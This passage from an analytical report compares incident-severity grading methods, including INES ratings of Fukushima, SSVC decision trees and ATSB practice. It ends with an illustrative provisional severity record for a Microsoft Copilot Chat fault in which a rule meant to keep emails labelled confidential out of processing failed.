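A range of four levels spans a factor of about 10,000, far beyond the point at which Mengesha and colleagues would abstain. IAEA instead suggests saying that the event is "at least Level 3", and raising that to "at least Level 5" once it is certain that the core has melted. A minimum is useful because it can be true from the start and stay true, but a headline writer may shorten "at least Level 3" to "Level 3".

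Japan's government gave the Fukushima nuclear accident a single provisional rating, Level 5, on 18 March 2011. On 12 April it raised the rating to Level 7, the top of the scale, according to METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011). Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributes the change to new data on the radiation released, not to any change at the plant. The public rating was therefore about a hundred times too low on the scale's own terms for 25 days, while "at least Level 5" would have been correct throughout.

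Even the Level 7 rating was provisional. METI, the Japanese economy ministry, left the official rating to a committee of experts, who would decide once the causes were clear and measures to prevent a repeat were in place. It gave no date for the decision. The IAEA's guidance doesn't require a date either. Officials should say when a rating will come "if possible", and should issue a final one only when they are confident that it won't change. A grade can therefore stay provisional indefinitely. Similarly, Microsoft warns that the scope of an advisory may change but doesn't say when anyone will check.

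The IAEA warns that revising a rating with every new piece of information may suggest that nobody understands the situation. A fixed review date deals with this fairly well, because readers know when to expect a change. The IAEA also asks officials to explain why a rating changed, and in particular whether the accident got worse or the estimate became more accurate.

Spring and colleagues timestamp every answer and suggest how often to recheck it, depending on how fast it can change. They recommend that an organisation look for signs of attack every day but review a flaw's effect on public safety only once a year. For a leak, the number of people affected might need rechecking weekly during an investigation, while the kind of data might hardly ever need it.

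### A decision in place of a grade

Spring and colleagues would rather give a repair team an instruction than a severity number, because "decisions are not numbers". In SSVC, the team answers a few questions in words and follows a decision tree to "defer", "scheduled", "out-of-cycle" or "immediate". Vendors and users of software have different trees because they face different choices. Anyone can trace how an answer led to a result, which is impossible with a score built from fitted constants.

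A tree for data leaks might look like this, as an invented example:

1. Is the assistant still exposing data? If so, switch off the feature.
2. Can existing logs show who received the data? If so, read them before doing anything else.
3. If they can't, could the data seriously harm someone? If so, warn the people concerned. If not, schedule a repair.

Failure B goes to the log review at the second question without anyone having to estimate a probability, which is an advantage over every kind of grade discussed so far.

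But the result no longer measures severity. A leak of one diagnosis and a leak of 100,000 could both end in "warn the people concerned", so an analyst couldn't use the answers to compare one year's failures with the next year's. The method also still depends on judgement, since whoever draws the tree decides what counts as serious harm. Spring and colleagues describe their trees as hypotheses that need testing. SSVC covers the risk that someone will exploit a flaw, so its standard questions don't fit a fault without an attacker.

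### Who should do the grading

Microsoft graded its own fault, and only Microsoft had complete evidence of the fault's scope. Vendors don't always grade themselves leniently, as the EchoLeak score shows. But outsiders could check that score against a public vector, and an "advisory" tag doesn't come with one.

Nuclear regulators do some of this work for the plants they oversee. In the United States, the NRC evaluates the events reported to its operations centre, except medical ones, and sends the more serious ratings to the IAEA. In Japan, two government bodies estimated the Fukushima release. One analysed the reactors and got 370,000 terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. The other worked backwards from radiation readings in the environment and got 630,000. Both estimates were well into Level 7, and together they were better evidence for that rating than either alone.

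International oversight was more limited. Denis Flory, then the IAEA's head of nuclear safety, said that giving an independent view had been the hardest part for the agency (Dalton, 2012, *INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*). Until September 2011, the IAEA's job was only to pass on what countries told it.

The ATSB is further removed from the people it grades. It is separate from the regulator and the airlines, and the law bars it from assigning blame, so an airline has less to fear from an honest report. Its automatic rules also limit how much one analyst's sympathy can affect a score.

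The analogy with reactors fails on outside verification. Anyone with a detector can measure radiation that leaves a plant, but a summary that Copilot shows to the wrong person leaves traces mainly in Microsoft's own logs, so an outside grader would have no second source to compare with the company's account.

A sensible split is for the vendor to supply the facts, such as counts, dates and what the logs cover, and for someone else to grade the failure using published rules. A data-protection regulator could grade large failures, and each customer could grade the part that affects it. If the vendor supplies no facts, the outside grader can still record the worst credible grade and name what is missing. I think outside grading is better than letting the vendor grade alone, though it only works if the vendor cares how the grade looks.

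### A sample record for the Copilot fault

The IAEA advises officials making public statements about nuclear events to use plain language, state the confirmed consequences, estimate how many people were exposed, mention protective action, and say clearly when there were no consequences. The record below takes this advice as a reasonable starting point and adds what is still uncertain. It is this report's illustration, dated 20 February 2026, and neither Microsoft nor any regulator has issued such a record. It assumes a scale of four grades, Low, Medium, High and Critical.

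| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What failed | A rule that should have kept Copilot Chat from processing emails labelled confidential; it failed in Sent Items and Drafts |
| Severity range | Low to High |
| Working grade | High, provisional |
| Kind of data | Emails that senders had labelled confidential; contents unknown, possibly including health or pay details |
| Number affected | Unknown. More than one organisation; at most, those that had set up such a rule, a number only Microsoft could supply |
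| Time undetected | Unknown. From less than a day to about seven months |
| Barrier that remained | Users' own permissions; assumed, on Microsoft's word |
| Confidence | High that the rule failed; low that only the authors saw summaries |
| Action taken | Fix deployed to most affected environments |
| Evidence that would lower the grade | Stored responses showing that every summary went to the email's author |
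| Evidence that would raise it | Any summary that reached a person without permission to read the email |
| Source of facts | Microsoft's notices, customers' reports and the press |
| Review date | 6 March 2026, or sooner if Microsoft publishes a count |

The range starts at Low rather than zero because a control that customers relied on stopped working, and INES counts lost defence in depth for the same reason. It ends at High because a Critical grade would require sensitive emails to have reached many people who had no right to them, and nobody had reported even one such case.

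The failure could have gone undetected for anywhere from almost no time to roughly seven months. Microsoft gave 21 January as the start, and customers complained that same day. But Microsoft had not said when the defect entered the code, so the email control could have been failing since it became available in preview in mid-2025.

A repair team needs one grade to sort by, so the working grade is the top of the range. Any customer could replace it with a more accurate grade for its own organisation. For example, an administrator who searched Copilot's stored responses and found only people reading email they had written could enter Low, with high confidence, and close the record.

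The vendor-wide record is harder to close. If Microsoft had published nothing by 6 March, the grader would keep the High grade, set another review date and note that one review had taken place without evidence.
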